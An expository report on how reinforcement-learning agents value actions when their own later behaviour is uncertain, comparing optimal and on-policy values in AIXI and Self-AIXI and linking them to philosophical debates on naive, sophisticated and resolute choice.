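# Planning for reward when present choices shape one's own later behaviour

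## Rewards, policies and the two values of an action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error, with a numerical reward as their only measure of success. Many actions matter more for what they make possible later than for their immediate reward, and what happens later depends partly on what the agent does then. To plan, an agent therefore needs some assumption about its own later behaviour. It can assume that it will act in the best possible way from the next step on, or it can predict how it will act, as it would predict any other event, and choose its present action based on that prediction. The two approaches often lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different ones when an action is worth taking only if the agent follows it up well and the agent has some doubt that it will.

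The theory of idealised agents, known as general reinforcement learning, gives both assumptions an exact form.

### Histories, environments and policies

At each time step, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

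The environment and the policy together generate the history. The environment, ν, gives the probability ν(e | h,a) of the next percept e after history h and action a. The policy, π, gives the probability π(a | h) that the agent takes action a after history h. The probability of any whole history is the product of these probabilities over all its steps.

Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The general theory drops this restriction, so the next percept and the agent's next action may both depend on the whole history. A policy specifies what the agent would do after every possible history, including histories that never occur, and it includes any learning the agent does along the way. A robot that behaves differently on its hundredth visit to a room than on its first may be following the same policy throughout,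 because a different history precedes each visit.

Rewards that keep arriving for ever can add up to infinity, so the theory gives later ones less weight. Under geometric discounting, a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy after history h is the expected discounted reward from following it:

V^π(h) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

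Here r₀ is the next reward, and E is the average over everything that π and ν may produce from h onwards. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1, so a policy that earns 0.5 at every step has the value 0.5. Kim and Lee (2026) also use this factor in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. With γ = 0.99, all rewards after the next 459 steps together carry less than a hundredth of the total weight.

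Geometric discounting is time-consistent, meaning that an agent's preference between two later rewards does not change as time passes. An agent that always counted only the next ten steps would not be time-consistent. Tomorrow it would care about a reward that it ignores today, so it would make a plan and then drop it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, treat this as bad planning, because the agent has wrongly predicted its own actions. Shifting preferences are a familiar reason to distrust one's later self, but they do not arise with geometric discounting, so any remaining distrust must have another source.

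### Two values for one action

To choose an action, the agent needs a value for each action open to it. The on-policy value Q^π(h,a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a now and following policy π ever after. It satisfies a pair of equations named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q^π(h,a) = Σ_e ν(e | h,a) · [ (1 − γ)r + γV^π(hae) ]

V^π(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) · Q^π(h,a)

Here hae is the history h extended by the action a and the percept e, and r is the reward contained in e. The upper equation averages over what the environment may do next, adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of continuing. The lower equation averages over the actions the agent may take next, weighted by their probabilities under π. Q^π(h,a) is defined for any present action a, including an off-policy action, which is one that π would never take at h.

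The optimal value Q*(h,a) is the expected discounted reward of taking a now and acting in the best possible way ever after. Its equations are:

Q*(h,a) = Σ_e ν(e | h,a) · [ (1 − γ)r + γV*(hae) ]

V*(h) = max_a Q*(h,a)

The optimal equations differ from the on-policy equations only in how they treat the agent's later actions. They pick the best action instead of weighting the actions by their probabilities. Leike writes V* out in full as a maximum over the present action, then a sum over the percepts that may follow, with the two alternating until the horizon. In this expression, only the percepts are assigned probabilities.

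Q*(h,a) is the highest value that any later policy could achieve, so Q^π(h,a) never exceeds it. Correctly predicting one's own later behaviour can therefore lower an action's estimated value below the optimal estimate. The reduction may differ between actions, which can change their ranking. If π is optimal, the two values are equal.

There are still reasons to work with Q^π. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* that on-policy values are typically easier to estimate than optimal ones, and they build an agent, Self-AIXI, on that basis. (Their Bellman equation lacks the factor 1 − γ, although they normalise V in the same way.) *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) supports using Q^π for a more psychological reason, because people plan their later actions without knowing which strategy they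 will eventually follow.

### An unknown environment, and AIXI

Everything so far takes the environment ν as known. An agent that does not know its environment can start from a list of hypotheses, give each a positive prior weight w(ν), and predict with their weighted average. This average is the Bayesian mixture ξ:

ξ(e | h,a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h,a)

After each percept, the agent multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by ν(e | h,a) / ξ(e | h,a). A hypothesis's weight doubles if it assigned the percept twice the probability that the mixture did. The prior contains a grain of truth if the true environment is one of the hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates a classic theorem that, in this case, the mixture's predictions converge to the correct ones along the history that the agent actually produces. The theorem does not cover the consequences of actions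 that the agent never takes.

Uncertainty about the environment affects the two values differently. A fixed policy's value under the mixture ξ is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. The optimal value under ξ is at most the weighted average of the optimal values in those environments, and it can be lower. Suppose that one of two doors hides a reward of 1, and that the agent may open only one door and thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. The optimal value is 1 in either environment alone, but no policy can expect more than 0.5 under the mixture. "The best possible way" in the definition of Q* therefore means the best that an agent can do with what it will know when it chooses each action.

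AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, applies this scheme to the widest class of hypotheses that a computer could in principle represent. Its mixture covers, roughly speaking, every environment that some program can generate. Each has prior weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so that every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest optimal value under this universal mixture:

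AIXI(h) = argmax_a Q*_ξ(h,a)

No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, so AIXI serves as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent achieves a higher expected reward on average under the universal prior, though some may do better in particular environments. How reassuring this is depends on the choice of prior, which the definition leaves open. Leike shows that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

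AIXI never predicts its own later actions. The mixture ξ gives probabilities for percepts and takes actions only as inputs. The calculation assigns no probabilities to AIXI's later actions because it takes the maximum over them instead. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, says of AIXI that "it does not predict its own decisions, it plans them." *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such an agent to a man playing a video game. He has to understand the game but does not have to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect him.

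Within its own model, AIXI is justified in assuming that it will follow its plan. Its discounting is time-consistent, so, as Leike notes, reaching a history does not change what the agent had planned to do there. It computes the same maximum when it arrives as it did in advance. The plan reliably predicts AIXI's later actions as long as that computation alone determines them.

### Sink or swim

An example that Wyeth published and credits to a contributor called Diffractor shows the difference between the two values. An agent stands on an island and would rather be on another one. It can stay or jump into the water. Once in the water, it is fully able to swim across, but it can also sink and drown.

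Wyeth gives no numbers for the story, so this report uses illustrative payoffs of 0.5 for staying, 1 for swimming across and 0 for sinking. Each payoff is the value of the agent's whole remaining future. The agent has only one chance to jump, so if it stays, it gets 0.5 whatever it does afterwards.

An agent that goes by the optimal value assumes the better of the two actions in the water:

Q*(jump) = max(1, 0) = 1

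This beats 0.5, so it jumps. An agent that predicts its own conduct needs the probability p that it will swim once it is in the water:

Q^π(jump) = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

For this agent jumping pays only if p exceeds 0.5. (The sums ignore the delay between the jump and the first stroke. If the jump itself brings no reward, discounting turns the two values into γ and γp and raises the threshold to 0.5/γ, or about 0.505 when γ is 0.99.)

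Either value can lead an agent to the worse choice. Suppose an agent estimates p at 0.4 and therefore stays on the shore. If it would in fact have swum, it forgoes half of the available reward. But if the estimate is accurate, an agent that jumps because of Q* will drown six times in ten and average 0.4, which is less than it had on the shore. The better choice depends on whether p describes the agent correctly, which the formulas can't establish. Drowning is also irreversible, which makes it a trap in the technical sense, and the danger of traps is separate from an agent's uncertainty about its own later behaviour.

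### Three ways in which later conduct can depend on a present action

The probability p can stand for quite different facts about the agent.

In the simplest case the agent has one fixed policy, and jumping gives that policy a different history to act on. The policy already specifies how the agent acts in the water, and p is the probability π(swim | h) at a history h that ends with the jump. A learning agent can also have a fixed policy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning follow a single policy over histories, even though the action they prefer in a given state changes as they learn.

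Alternatively, the agent may not know which policy it has, and its present action can then be evidence of which one it is. Everitt, Leike and Hutter describe agents whose actions depend partly on a hidden state that the agents cannot inspect. In their example, looking at pictures of cats may be a way to procrastinate and also a sign of bad air in the room. Evidential evaluation updates the belief about the hidden state on the action being considered. Causal evaluation leaves that belief unchanged because the action does not cause the hidden state.

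The choice between them can decide whether the agent jumps. Suppose that the agent is either steady, in which case it will swim, or panicky, in which case it will sink, and that it gives itself a probability of 0.4 of being steady. Suppose also that steady agents jump nine times in ten and panicky ones three times in ten. Causal evaluation keeps p at 0.4, and the agent stays. Evidential evaluation asks how likely an agent that jumps is to be steady:

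p = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 2/3

On this reckoning the agent should jump, although jumping does nothing to make it steady.

Finally, the action may alter the mechanism that will choose later actions. The water might be so cold that it disrupts the agent's control of its limbs, whatever policy it had on the shore. Everitt, Filan and colleagues model this by giving every action two parts, an effect on the world and the name of the policy that will select the next action. Their examples include a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Causal evaluation has to take such a change into account as well, because the action causes it. These cases differ from ordinary learning because the agent's earlier function from histories to actions no longer gives its later actions.

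AIXI's calculation accounts for changes to the history, because it includes a best action for every history that might arise. It does not account for what a choice reveals about the agent's own policy, or for damage to the machinery that will make the next choice.

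## Planning for what one could do and for what one will do

Economists and philosophers argued about these two ways of planning long before Hutter defined AIXI. Their examples concern people who save money, try drugs or put off work. Unlike AIXI, these people have good reason to expect that they will not carry out the plan that looks best to them now.

### Plans that a later self abandons

The modern discussion begins with the economist Robert Strotz. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has to spread a fixed stock of goods over a period of time and who faces no uncertainty at all. At date τ, this person ranks the possible plans by the quantity

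Φ_τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

Here C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it brings at that moment, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far t lies from the present date τ. Under the best plan, a little more consumption would add the same weighted satisfaction at every date. When the person reconsiders at a later τ, the weights are measured from that new date, and the same calculation generally picks a different plan for the remaining days, even though the person has learned nothing new and their tastes have not changed unexpectedly.

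Strotz showed that the person will confirm the original plan at every later date only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, which is the continuous form of geometric discounting. Someone who discounts this way and decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 makes the same decision they would make in 1957. They can also give extra weight to particular calendar dates without later changing the plan. In Strotz's example, the pleasure of drinking champagne on his birthday may count for more because of the date, but that extra weight stays the same as the day approaches.

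According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), psychological experiments suggest that people and other animals often prefer a large late reward to a small early one while both are distant, but reverse that preference when the small one is close. Someone who sincerely means to save for retirement may therefore prefer to indulge once more each time they have a chance to save.

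An action can also cause the change of preference. In an example from Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), which the economist Lotito discusses, a person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to try it and then stop, and they would rather never try it than become addicted. But once they had taken it, they would want to continue, so they would not stop even though they could.

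### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A small example shows how an agent can respond to such a conflict. Suppose that the agent gives full weight to a reward it receives today and half weight to every later reward, however distant. On day 1 it may take a reward of 4, which ends the matter, or it may continue. If it continues, it can take 6 on day 2 or wait and receive 10 on day 3. The value of each outcome depends on the day on which the agent assesses it:

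| Outcome | Value on day 1 | Value on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 on day 1 | 4 | already past |
| 6 on day 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 on day 3 | 5 | 5 |

On day 1, the agent wants to continue and wait for the 10. On day 2 it will prefer the 6, because the 6 then counts in full while the 10 still counts for half.

A naive agent assumes that it can follow any path through the decision problem, so it starts on the one that looks best now. It continues because it expects to get 5. On day 2 it changes its mind and takes the 6, which it valued at only 3 on day 1. By its day 1 values, it should have taken the 4.

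A sophisticated agent works backwards. It predicts that it will take the 6 on day 2, so it values continuing at 3 and takes the 4 instead. Strotz calls this approach consistent planning, and describes the task as finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow." An agent that is unsure of itself can use a probability. If it thinks it will wait on day 2 with probability q, continuing is worth

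5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 2q

on day 1, and it should continue only if q exceeds one half.

A resolute agent continues on day 1, and on day 2 it waits because that was its plan. It receives the 10, which was worth 5 on day 1.

Strotz also discusses precommitment, in which the agent removes or penalises the later option that would tempt it. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast before his ship passes the Sirens. Strotz chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this cost him interest. In the example, the agent would gain by giving up anything worth less than 1 on day 1 to have the 6 removed in advance, because the commitment raises the value of its prospects from 4 to 5. Commitment also has a disadvantage when the future is uncertain, since the agent can no longer respond to what it learns. Strotz thought this explained why people do not bind themselves more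 often.

These comparisons favour the standard of day 1. In plain totals, the naive agent receives 6 and the sophisticated agent only 4, and on day 2 the naive agent has nothing to complain about. Strotz did not think there was a neutral way to decide whose standard should count. He compared a person's successive selves to a family of brothers in which the oldest always controls the income from an estate, and each year the oldest dies.

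In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, arguing that a rational agent can coordinate with its later selves by letting its plans guide it. In the example, an agent that takes the 4 on day 1 has nothing to look forward to on day 2, while an agent that continues and waits has a prospect worth 5 on both days. The resolute course is therefore better than the sophisticated one by the standard of either day. A sophisticated agent misses this gain because it knows that on day 2 it could do better still by dropping the plan.

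The usual objection is that the resolute agent waits on day 2 although it prefers the 6. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, choosing against one's preferences for the sake of an earlier plan seems to conflict with the notion of a preference. If the agent cares about keeping to its plans, the value of the outcomes should already include that concern. In the example, breaking the plan would have to reduce the day-2 value of the 6 by more than 1. The agent would then prefer to wait and would need no special rule to make it do so.

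Defenders of resolute choice may mean instead that day 2 brings no new choice, because the agent made its decision on day 1. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this idea. A scientist offers a person 10,000 dollars for forming the intention, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day that will make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money does not depend on whether the person drinks. By noon there is no reason left to drink, and a person who foresees this seems unable to form the intention.

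Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a rational person can win the money. On his account, a real decision before midnight includes a refusal to reconsider, and it causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The person therefore weighs the two effects together, and the money outweighs the illness. On this reading, resolute choice is a form of precommitment that needs no external constraint, and whether it works depends on what the agent can in fact do. An agent that can bind itself this way gets 5 in the example, but one that wrongly believes it can will continue on day 1 and take the 6 on day 2, just like a naive agent.

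### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they ask what someone ought to do now if they could act well later but will not. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) gives the example of Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though nothing would stop him from writing it. That is the worst outcome, because the book will go unreviewed. If he declines, someone less suitable will review it.

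Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that he ought to decline, because they judge each option by what would happen if he took it, including what he would freely do later. Possibilists therefore assess the first step as Q* does, and actualists as Q^π does, although the philosophers are arguing about obligations as well as plans.

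Critics object that actualism lets people escape obligations through their own faults. Under actualism, a conscientious colleague would have to accept the review, while Procrastinate is allowed to decline it because he is lazy. In a more extreme case, a man could easily injure nobody, but out of malice he will injure two people unless he injures one. Actualism seems to imply that he ought to injure the one.

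Jackson and Pargetter's theory allows a reply, because it also applies to longer courses of action. Accepting and writing is better than any other complete course, so Procrastinate ought to accept and write, and he fails in this obligation even if he rightly declines. Likewise, the malicious man ought to injure nobody. Awkwardly, the reply implies that Procrastinate ought to accept and write but ought not to accept, and he cannot meet both obligations. Actualists can answer that he ought to decline only because he would not write the review, and that this obligation would disappear if he were going to write it.

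The main objection to possibilism is that its advice about the first step can lead to the worst result. Procrastinate accepts the invitation, as possibilists say he should, and nobody reviews the book. Possibilists such as Michael Zimmerman can reply that Procrastinate followed only half of their advice, and that his fault was in not writing the review. They can add a conditional obligation, that he ought to decline if he is not going to write it. But if he knows he will not write it, the conditional obligation is the one he should use to answer the invitation, and it agrees with actualism. Possibilists have a better case when Procrastinate can still influence whether he writes the review, because he may then be treating as fixed something he could change.

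Douglas Portmore's intermediate view, securitism, makes the answer depend on what Procrastinate can secure now. He ought to accept if a firm resolution today would lead him to write the review, and decline if no resolution he could form today would do so. The same distinction separates an agent that can bind itself from one that only believes it can. Securitism still excuses people whose laziness would survive any resolution, so the complaint against actualism applies to it too, though in fewer cases.

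### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Some decision theorists deny that an agent can predict its own action while deciding whether to take it. The philosopher Isaac Levi expressed this in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Spohn had defended a similar principle, "no probabilities for acts", in 1977. Spohn's reason is that an agent forms its intention from its desires and its beliefs about other things. It may well then believe that it will do what it intends, but this belief results from the decision and plays no part in making it.

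Spohn's basic model therefore has no single probability distribution over actions and events together. It has a separate distribution p_h over events for each course of action h, and the agent chooses the h with the highest expected utility:

Σ_w u(h,w) · p_h(w)

Here w is a possible course of events and u is the utility of the combination. AIXI's mixture treats actions in the same way.

One argument for the principle concerns bets. Suppose someone is deciding whether to travel by train, and a friend offers them a bet that pays if they do. The bet gives them a new reason to take the train, so the odds they would accept do not reveal how likely they thought it was beforehand. Critics can reply that this shows only that bets are a poor way to measure such beliefs, and that the person may still have them.

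Agents that use evidential evaluation face a different difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an agent that is certain not to take an action gives it probability zero, so probabilities conditional on that action are undefined. Adding a little uncertainty does not solve the problem. In their example, an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays have disrupted its workings. Taking that action would be evidence of damage, and the agent would then pay a significant sum for a reset, so it may reject the action. Causal evaluation avoids this mistake because the action does not cause the cosmic rays.

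These arguments apply to an action that the agent can settle now. For planning, it matters more whether they also apply to later actions. If they did, the agent in the worked example could not use the probability q on day 1 and could only compare complete plans, as the naive agent does. Spohn's basic model does leave out probabilities for all the agent's later actions, but he calls its decision rule naive, because the agent needs to choose only its first action and can usually choose the others when it knows more.

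Spohn considers two grounds for allowing probabilities for later actions. First, an agent that adopts a strategy, such as taking the bus if it rains and walking otherwise, can work out the probability of each action from the chance of rain. Second, an agent can reason about the causes of its own behaviour as it does about other people's. People know, for example, that they will brush their teeth tonight and drive on the usual side of the road tomorrow. Spohn thinks that such predictions should rest on decision theory wherever the behaviour is under rational control. The agent predicts its future beliefs and desires, then works out what it would be rational to do given them. If fear will keep someone from hiking through a gorge whatever they decide, Spohn treats their staying away as an event to take into account, and no longer as an action to choose.

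His larger model includes the agent's decisions as well as its actions. From the agent's current point of view, an action has no probability if the present decision settles it, but can have one if it depends on a later decision. The date of the action therefore doesn't matter. In the toxin puzzle, the person decides before midnight whether to drink at noon the next day, so the decision should not use a probability of drinking. The agent in the worked example needs q because, unless it is resolute, it cannot settle on day 1 what it will do on day 2.

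Professor Procrastinate's position is less clear, because resolving today to write the review may make him somewhat more likely to write it without guaranteeing that he will. His probability of writing would then depend on what he resolves, so he has to estimate it for each resolution he could form and then choose among those resolutions. He can therefore predict his own behaviour and still deliberate about what to do, but he cannot excuse himself by pointing to what he would do if he made no effort.

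### When the two ways of planning agree

The two ways of planning lead to the same choice when the agent's preferences are consistent over time, its later self can carry out the best plan, and the agent correctly expects that self to choose the best available action. Then Q^π(h,a) equals Q*(h,a) for every present action a. Each condition can fail while the others hold. The agent in the worked example can wait for the 10 but will not want to. A swimmer whose limbs have gone numb may want to reach the other island but be unable to. An agent that is willing and able to swim may still stay on the shore because it underestimates itself.

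Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter worked out which discount schemes keep preferences consistent in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). In their framework, an agent of age k gives the weight d^k_t to a reward at time t, so its way of discounting may change as it grows older. The scheme is time-consistent exactly when for every age k there is a positive constant α_k such that

d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for all t ≥ k

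In other words, the agent may rescale its remaining weights as it ages, but it must keep their ratios the same. Geometric discounting meets this condition because moving the starting date multiplies every weight by the same number. So does an agent with a fixed lifetime, which counts all rewards equally up to a certain date and ignores later ones, and an agent that gives a reward at time t the weight 1/t², with t counted from the start of its life. These weights do not contradict Strotz's result, which covers only weights that depend on how far away a reward is from the present.

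Hyperbolic discounting fails the condition. In a simple version, an agent of age k weights a reward at time t by 1/(1 + t − k). At age 1, a reward at time 10 counts 1.1 times as much as one at time 11, but at age 10 it counts twice as much. The half weights in the worked example also fail, because days 2 and 3 count equally on day 1, but on day 2 that day counts twice as much as day 3. When an agent knows its scheme is inconsistent, Lattimore and Hutter treat planning as a game between its successive selves. They prove that there is always a policy that none of these selves would want to depart from, given what the others do.

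Even an agent that discounts consistently can abandon its plans because of its attitude to risk. Consider a lottery with 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer the gamble. Now suppose they learn before choosing that their ticket is among the first 34. In both versions, they face the same choice between a certain 2,400 dollars and a 33-in-34 chance of 2,500. Anyone with both preferences who considers only what lies ahead will choose the same way in both versions, and so will break one of the two original plans.

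Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hammond showed that a sophisticated agent can be sure of carrying out the plan that looked best at the start only if it maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. AIXI does both. McClennen and the economist Mark Machina reject the argument's assumption that a rational agent has to be sophisticated.

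Preferences that change over time do not always make the two ways of planning disagree. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated choice produce the same consumption plan even though tastes change. Robert Pollak had shown in 1968 that naive and sophisticated savers behave alike if their utility is the logarithm of what they consume. Suppose that such a saver has to spread an amount W over three days and uses the half weights. The naive saver chooses c₁, c₂ and c₃ to maximise

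ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

and so spends W/2 on day 1, intending to spend W/4 on each of the other days. The sophisticated saver foresees that on day 2 they will divide what remains in the ratio two to one. With logarithms, this division changes the value of any amount saved by the same constant, so the sophisticated saver also spends W/2 on day 1. Both then spend W/3 on day 2 and W/6 on day 3. The naive saver is wrong about day 2, but the mistake does not affect what they do on day 1.

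When preferences are consistent, an agent can achieve the best result without planning its whole future at once. The one-shot deviation principle, a standard result in game theory and dynamic programming, gives the conditions. Suppose that an agent has a policy π and considers, at every possible history, whether it could gain by taking a different action once and then returning to π. If it could never gain in this way, π is optimal. In symbols, if

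Q^π(h,a) ≤ V^π(h)

for every history h and every action a, then no other policy has a higher value after any history.

The proof works backwards. Suppose some other policy σ does better than π by ε after some history. With rewards between 0 and 1 and geometric discounting, everything after the first n steps contributes at most γ^n to the value. If n is large enough that γ^n < ε, the agent can follow σ for n steps, return to π, and still do better than π. At the last of these n steps, the agent departs from π once and then returns to it. By assumption this gains nothing, so the agent can follow π at that step too without losing anything. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first. The agent then follows π throughout and still does better than π, which is impossible.

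The principle matters for a one-step planner, an agent that optimises only its current action and predicts its later ones. If, at every history, it correctly predicts its own policy and chooses the best current action given that prediction, its policy is optimal.

The proof relies on rewards in the distant future having little weight. Suppose an agent can either continue or stop at each step, and receives a reward of 1 only if it never stops. Always stopping passes the check, because continuing once and then stopping earns nothing, but never stopping would earn 1.

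The proof also requires the agent to use the same standard at every step. In the worked example, one policy is to take the 4 on day 1 and to take the 6 if the agent reaches day 2. Changing only the day 1 choice would lower the policy's value from 4 to 3 by day 1's standard. Changing only the day 2 choice would lower its value from 6 to 5 by day 2's standard. The policy therefore passes the check when each choice is judged by its own day's standard, but changing both choices would raise its value by day 1's standard from 4 to 5.

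Finally, the check has to include histories that the policy never reaches. Suppose an agent stays on the shore because its policy would have it sink in the water, where swimming would be better. This policy fails the check in the water. If the agent compares actions only on the shore and takes the sinking as given, it will find nothing to correct.

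## An agent that predicts its own later actions

Self-AIXI is a one-step planner that predicts its later actions from its past ones. Catt and colleagues designed it to find out whether an agent could match AIXI by learning about its own behaviour, without searching through plans.

### How Self-AIXI chooses an action

Self-AIXI has two Bayesian mixtures. The mixture ξ over environments works as it does in AIXI. The mixture ζ is the agent's self-model, and its hypotheses are policies that the agent might be following:

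ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

Here ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π after history h. When the agent takes an action a, it multiplies the weight of each policy by π(a | h) / ζ(a | h), so a policy gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than ζ did. The agent updates the two mixtures separately, as Wyeth notes. Percepts change only the weights of environments, and actions change only the weights of policies.

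At each step, Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest on-policy value:

π_S(h) = argmax_a Q^ζ_ξ(h,a)

Here π_S is Self-AIXI's own policy. To calculate Q^ζ_ξ(h,a), the agent assumes that it takes action a now, that ξ generates the percepts, and that ζ generates all its later actions. Kim and Lee describe this as the agent simulating its model of itself interacting with its model of the environment. The agent then acts, receives a percept, updates both mixtures and starts again.

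The action it takes is at least as good as the behaviour it predicts, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it:

V^ζ_ξ(h) = Σ_a ζ(a | h) · Q^ζ_ξ(h,a) ≤ max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h,a)

The left side is the value of behaving as predicted from now on, and the right side is the value of taking the best action once and then behaving as predicted. The gain may be small, since it comes from a single action. But the agent makes a choice like this at every step, and each choice is new data for the self-model. The self-model therefore learns to predict the improvements, and the agent bases its next improvement on a better prediction.

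Suppose an agent repeatedly presses one of two buttons, knowing that one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Its self-model contains a random policy, which presses either button with equal probability, and a greedy policy, which always presses the rewarded button. The agent gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so it expects an average reward of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 per step. In fact, it presses the rewarded button every time. Each press doubles the odds in favour of the greedy policy, because the press had a probability of 1 under that policy and 1/2 under the random one. After ten presses, the greedy policy has a weight of more than 0.99.

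This learning also affects decisions that depend on the agent's later behaviour. Suppose someone offers the agent a steady reward of 0.8 per step to give up the buttons, and both policies are equally likely to accept. At the start the agent would accept, because it expects only 0.55 from the buttons. After four presses, the greedy policy has a weight of 0.64 and the agent expects 0.82 from the buttons, so it would refuse. AIXI, with the same knowledge of the buttons, would refuse from the start because it plans to press the right one every time.

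The agent can learn this only if its self-model includes a policy that behaves as it does. If the self-model left out the greedy policy, the agent would keep expecting 0.5 per step while earning 1. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that π_S is among the hypotheses in ζ. They also note that a self-model covering all computable policies could represent the whole process of evaluating and improving a policy, and so could predict improvements the agent has not yet made. But π_S depends on ζ, so it is not obvious that any list of policies can contain it.

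### Prediction in place of search

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's maximum over the current action but replaces the maxima over later actions with averages weighted by ζ.

With two actions and two percepts, there are about 1.1 trillion different histories of 20 steps, and an exact calculation has to cover all of them for both AIXI and Self-AIXI. But Self-AIXI can estimate an average by sampling. If it simulates 2,500 futures for an action and averages their discounted rewards, the standard error is at most 0.01, however long the futures are. AIXI can't use such a simple average, because at every point in a simulated future it would first have to search for the best action.

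Pure planning is also wasteful, according to Catt and colleagues, because the agent has to plan again after each new observation and loses its earlier work. Self-AIXI keeps some of the benefit of its earlier choices in the weights of its self-model. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero do something similar. They search ahead for good moves and train a neural network to predict the moves that the search finds, which gives the next search a better starting point. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* presents Self-AIXI as an extreme case of this method, in which prediction replaces planning entirely. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares Self-AIXI to temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in which an agent corrects its estimate of an action's value using its estimate for the following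 step.

The disadvantage is that Self-AIXI must observe its own behaviour before it can rely on itself, as the button example shows. Catt and colleagues argue that its performance nevertheless approaches AIXI's in the long run, though their proof needs a disputed assumption. Like AIXI, the universal version of Self-AIXI is incomputable.

Catt and colleagues also see a safety advantage in keeping the self-model separate, since people could examine the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour without first separating them from its beliefs about the world. Designers would lose this advantage if they replaced the Bayesian self-model with a predictor they could not inspect.

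### Three ways to treat a choice as evidence

After Self-AIXI acts, it updates its self-model, treating the action as evidence about its policy. It is less clear whether the agent should also treat each possible action as evidence while it is still comparing them.

Everitt and colleagues studied a more general form of this problem. In their model, the hidden state s that influences the agent's actions can also influence its percepts, and the agent has a joint probability distribution μ over hidden states, actions and percepts. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps and looks for a policy that it would still consider best at every later history. It values an action by the expected sum of the next percept's utility and the value of continuing from there.

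Their three decision rules differ only in how the agent calculates this probability:

- Action-evidential: μ(e | h,a) = Σ_s μ(s | h,a) · μ(e | s,h,a)
- Policy-evidential: μ(e | h,π) = Σ_s μ(s | h,π) · μ(e | s,h,π)
- Causal: μ(e | h,do(a)) = Σ_s μ(s | h) · μ(e | s,h,a)

Under the action-evidential rule, the agent updates its belief about the hidden state s on its next action but not on its later ones. Under the policy-evidential rule, it updates on everything it plans to do for the rest of its life, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues describe these two kinds of evidence as "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". In the causal rule, do(a) means that the agent treats the action as if something outside the model had set it, so the action carries no information about s. Under all three rules, past actions count as evidence.

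There is only one causal rule because taking planned actions into account would not change the agent's prediction of the next percept. If the agent treats its later actions as set from outside, they give it no information about the hidden state, and they happen too late to influence that percept.

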